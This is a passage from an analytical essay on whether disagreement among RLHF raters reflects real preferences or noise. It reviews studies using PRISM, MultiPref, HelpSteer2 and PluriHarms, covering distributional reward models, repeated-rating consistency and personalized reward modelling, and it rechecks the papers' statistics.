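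For 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted two or more responses. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing one winner therefore discards answers that are valid within different cultural frames. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests a plainer reading. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. Suppose that each judgment were an independent coin toss with a 65% chance of "acceptable". The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response would be:

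3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

The chance that at least two of the three responses pass that test would be:

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81

So about 80% of prompts would show the pattern even if culture played no part. A stricter count gives a similar result. All three participants accepted two or more responses for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected from coin tosses.

Chua and colleagues also found that picking a winner for each prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, although participants accepted B slightly more often. But the top responses tied on 44 prompts. If ties went to the earliest letter, replacing the ratings with coin tosses would still give A about 56 wins.

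Cultural frames may still matter for some prompts, and participants mention them in their written reasons. But in 225 of 321 cases, a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt. This overlap affects how much harm a single reward model does. If most of the 40 people who would choose B also find A acceptable, giving everyone A harms them much less than the vote suggests.

### Whether reward models can tell

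A useful reward model gives two responses similar scores when people are split and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, do this. They trained some on majority labels and others on every rater's label. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to its higher-scored response being preferred.

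| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Training on every label made the models less confident, but by about as much on agreed pairs as on disputed ones.

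The team also tested a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The standard models, including two strong ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. They may have done slightly worse than chance because a pair counts as diverging only if at least one rater had a strong preference. The responses in such a pair may differ more visibly than two that everyone found nearly equal.

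Zhang and colleagues then built distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response. One version models each response's reward as a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and the difference between two rewards also follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted share of each answer matches the share of raters who gave it. It also treats the two rewards as more closely correlated when more raters call a tie, which narrows the curve for the difference.

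Suppose the average gap is 0.5 in A's favour. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of people should strongly prefer A and almost nobody should strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% should strongly prefer A and 16% should strongly prefer B. A standard reward model that learned only the average gap could not distinguish these cases.

The mean-and-variance model had an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices about as well as the standard models did. Another version predicted how likely raters were to give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treated a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s were likely. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, since even at 0.648 the model would rank a pair raters agreed on as more disputed than a diverging pair about 35% of the time.

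Bell curves also have only one peak. If half of people love a response and half hate it, a wide bell curve still puts many of them in the middle. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this by turning random noise into many sample scores, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. These scores can cluster in several places, and the researchers found more peaks in the predictions for responses on which people disagreed more. But a predicted spread, like a 60/40 vote, doesn't show why people disagree.

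The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested also tended to pick a winner when human raters disagreed. On MultiPref, it picked one in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, it did so less often for diverging pairs (57%) than for agreed ones (65%). *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting helped models trained with RLHF predict human disagreement, but found limits to the kind of reasoning that models learn from automatically checked answers.

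When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, Zhang and colleagues' judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked the user for clarification. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage it from asking what the user meant.

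## Evidence that some ratings are not stable preferences

Explaining disagreement by raters' values or tastes assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that researchers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

The argument that some ratings are not stable preferences draws on older survey research. Converse found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when interviewers asked it again months later. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference while answering.

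### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and propose a different way to handle each. Each example is a set of scores that one PRISM rater gave to the same response.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Discard or give less weight |
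| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot, which depends on what the rater happens to notice | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread response or a misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
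| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Repeating a question won't reveal that a rater consistently misreads it. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, but to a different question than the researchers intended.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

The team searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same item twice, and found 683 such pairs. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart, which the team counts as inconsistent. For comparison, two PRISM scores picked at random would differ by at least that much roughly 70% of the time, given the standard deviation of 29.3 points that Kirk and colleagues report.

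Only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

They selected the 44 pairs because the scores diverged, and they don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 57% that they call non-attitudes is therefore a share of the inconsistent repeats, and we can't use it to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The three scores for "Hello" probably account for three of the 44 pairs.

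The sorting is also partly circular. The team classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes and took this as support for its categories, but one of its criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content.

The paper's claim that all 44 pairs come from separate occasions is also doubtful. Kirk and colleagues found that identical responses in PRISM nearly always appeared together. Several of the examples seem to come from the middle of a conversation. In one, a user thanks the chatbot for investment advice. The user is unlikely to have typed that message in two conversations and received exactly the same reply. More likely, the user saw two identical replies at once and scored one 100 and the other 50, which suggests carelessness with the slider more than a change of mind. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which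 is hard to hit by accident when the numbers are hidden. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may never have moved it.

The paper reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs, but this is not good evidence of inconsistency. The overall rate is only 19.9%, and the 56.4% seems to come from a different set of pairs, used for a robustness check in the appendix. That set has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them differ by 15 points or more. Most are probably two different responses to the same message, which raters were supposed to score differently. PRISM has 8,011 opening messages with up to four responses each, enough for about 48,000 such pairs. The appendix also gives an earlier figure, that 26.55% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If that describes the smaller set, the typical rater had no inconsistent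 pairs in it.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three.

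| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor's boron controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the reactor prompts 100 and 0.

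A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdowns. On average, raters scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so many of them apparently saw a real difference. Li and colleagues had also used a language model to write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar prompts in their dataset may have been written to differ in harmfulness.

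The app prompts are better evidence. Their average scores are almost the same, but more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. However, one prompt includes the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other includes a request for "detailed steps", and different people could reasonably object to different wordings.

### Whether inconsistent raters distort the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues say that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

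The paper repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add these two counts. The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves' averages, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Some verdicts would also flip by chance with any group of five, and the paper reports no comparison with a random half of the raters.

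"Inconsistent" also means something different here. For each rater, the team divided the variance of their scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones therefore looks less consistent than one who gives them all a score of 90.

By this measure, the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments are biased towards permissiveness. But the limits of the scale could produce the same pattern. For example, a lenient rater might score four prompts on a theme 40, 60, 80 and 100. A strict rater who scores each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, gives 70, 90, 100 and 100. The strict rater's variance is 150 rather than 500 only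 because the scale stops at 100.

Dividing by the rater's usual variance corrects for only part of this. Suppose the lenient rater also gives four harmless prompts 0, 0, 10 and 20, and the strict rater again rates each one 30 points higher. The strict rater's inconsistency ratio is still less than half the lenient rater's. So the correlation does not show that strict raters have more stable opinions.

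This weakens one of the paper's replies to critics. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer statistical model, such as one with separate parameters for each rater, could absorb some of the noise. But they reply that such a model would handle a lean towards permissive answers poorly, and that their four categories need different remedies. The second point is more convincing, because no noise model can use a single answer to distinguish a rater who had no opinion from one who misunderstood the question.

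Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The team replies that inconsistencies also occur among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items sensibly. It gives no figures, and raters can pass a check without reading every response carefully.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants compared two chatbot responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

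| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This much instability could produce more disagreement than OpenAI's early studies found, even if everyone had the same tastes. If people picked their favourite of two responses 80% of the time, they would match their own earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two people with the same favourite would agree with each other at the same rate.

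But these results come from only ten people. With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may be switches to a tie rather than reversals.

Raters can be more consistent when the question is simpler. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original.

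### Whether knowing the rater helps

Few datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same rater, but researchers can also separate lasting differences from noise by trying to predict a rater's unseen choices, because only lasting differences make those choices easier to predict.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested this on PRISM. Raj first trained one reward model on many people's choices. For people outside the training data, it identified the preferred response 64.0% of the time. Raj then used some of each rater's scores to fit a personal straight line:

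predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset measures how generous a rater is overall, and the slope measures how much their scores change when the reward changes. A line fitted to only a few scores is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's estimates towards the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate.

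The personal lines reduced the typical error on unseen scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Personal offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the gain comes from learning that some people give higher scores to everything. This supports the suspicion that people in PRISM use the slider differently. These habits last for at least a while, since the gain was still 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. Demographics were a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

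The personal lines do not help predict which response a rater will prefer. A line that slopes upward never changes the order of two responses, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without them.

Movva and colleagues tested whether a rater's taste in format helps predict their choices. They fitted a general model to Community Alignment's less active raters, then used up to 16 conversations from each active rater to learn how much that person liked paragraphs or lists. This raised the AUROC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature of the responses. Raters also differed, though less, over some features closer to values, such as offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details.

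The gains from fitting reward models to individuals are far larger with simulated people than with real ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on three datasets. The first contains real judgments of Reddit summaries by the five most active raters in OpenAI's early study. The second, Personal-LLM, uses eight existing reward models in place of people. The third, P-SOUPS, simulates users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style.

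| Study and data | Raters | Measure | Pooled model | Knowing the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj, PRISM | Real | Typical error in points | 25.5 | 23.3 |
| Raj, PRISM | Real | Pairs predicted correctly | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Movva and colleagues, Community Alignment | Real | AUROC | – | Up to 1.1% higher |
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | Pairs predicted correctly | 64% | 68% |
| Dong and colleagues, Personal-LLM | Simulated | Pairs predicted correctly | 74% | 88% |
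| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | Simulated | Pairs predicted correctly | 49% | 86% |

Even the four-point gain on real summaries may overstate how much knowing the rater helps, because it comes from the best of several methods. Training a separate model for each rater gave 62%, worse than pooling, and a ready-made reward model that was not trained on these raters' choices got 65%.

The simulated users always give the same answer to the same question, and in P-SOUPS their preferences conflict so much that a model trained on their pooled answers can do no better than chance. Large gains on such data show that the methods can find stable differences where they exist, but they don't show that real people differ as much.

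The small gains with real people don't rule out larger lasting differences between them either. Raj's lines can't change the order of responses, Movva and colleagues adjusted only one feature, and the five summary raters had passed OpenAI's screening and mostly agreed with each other. But instability also limits how well any method can predict choices. If people generally repeated only 68% of their choices, even a perfect model of each person would predict between 68% and 80% of them. It would predict 68% if some choices were fixed and the rest were coin tosses, and 80% if all choices were equally unstable.
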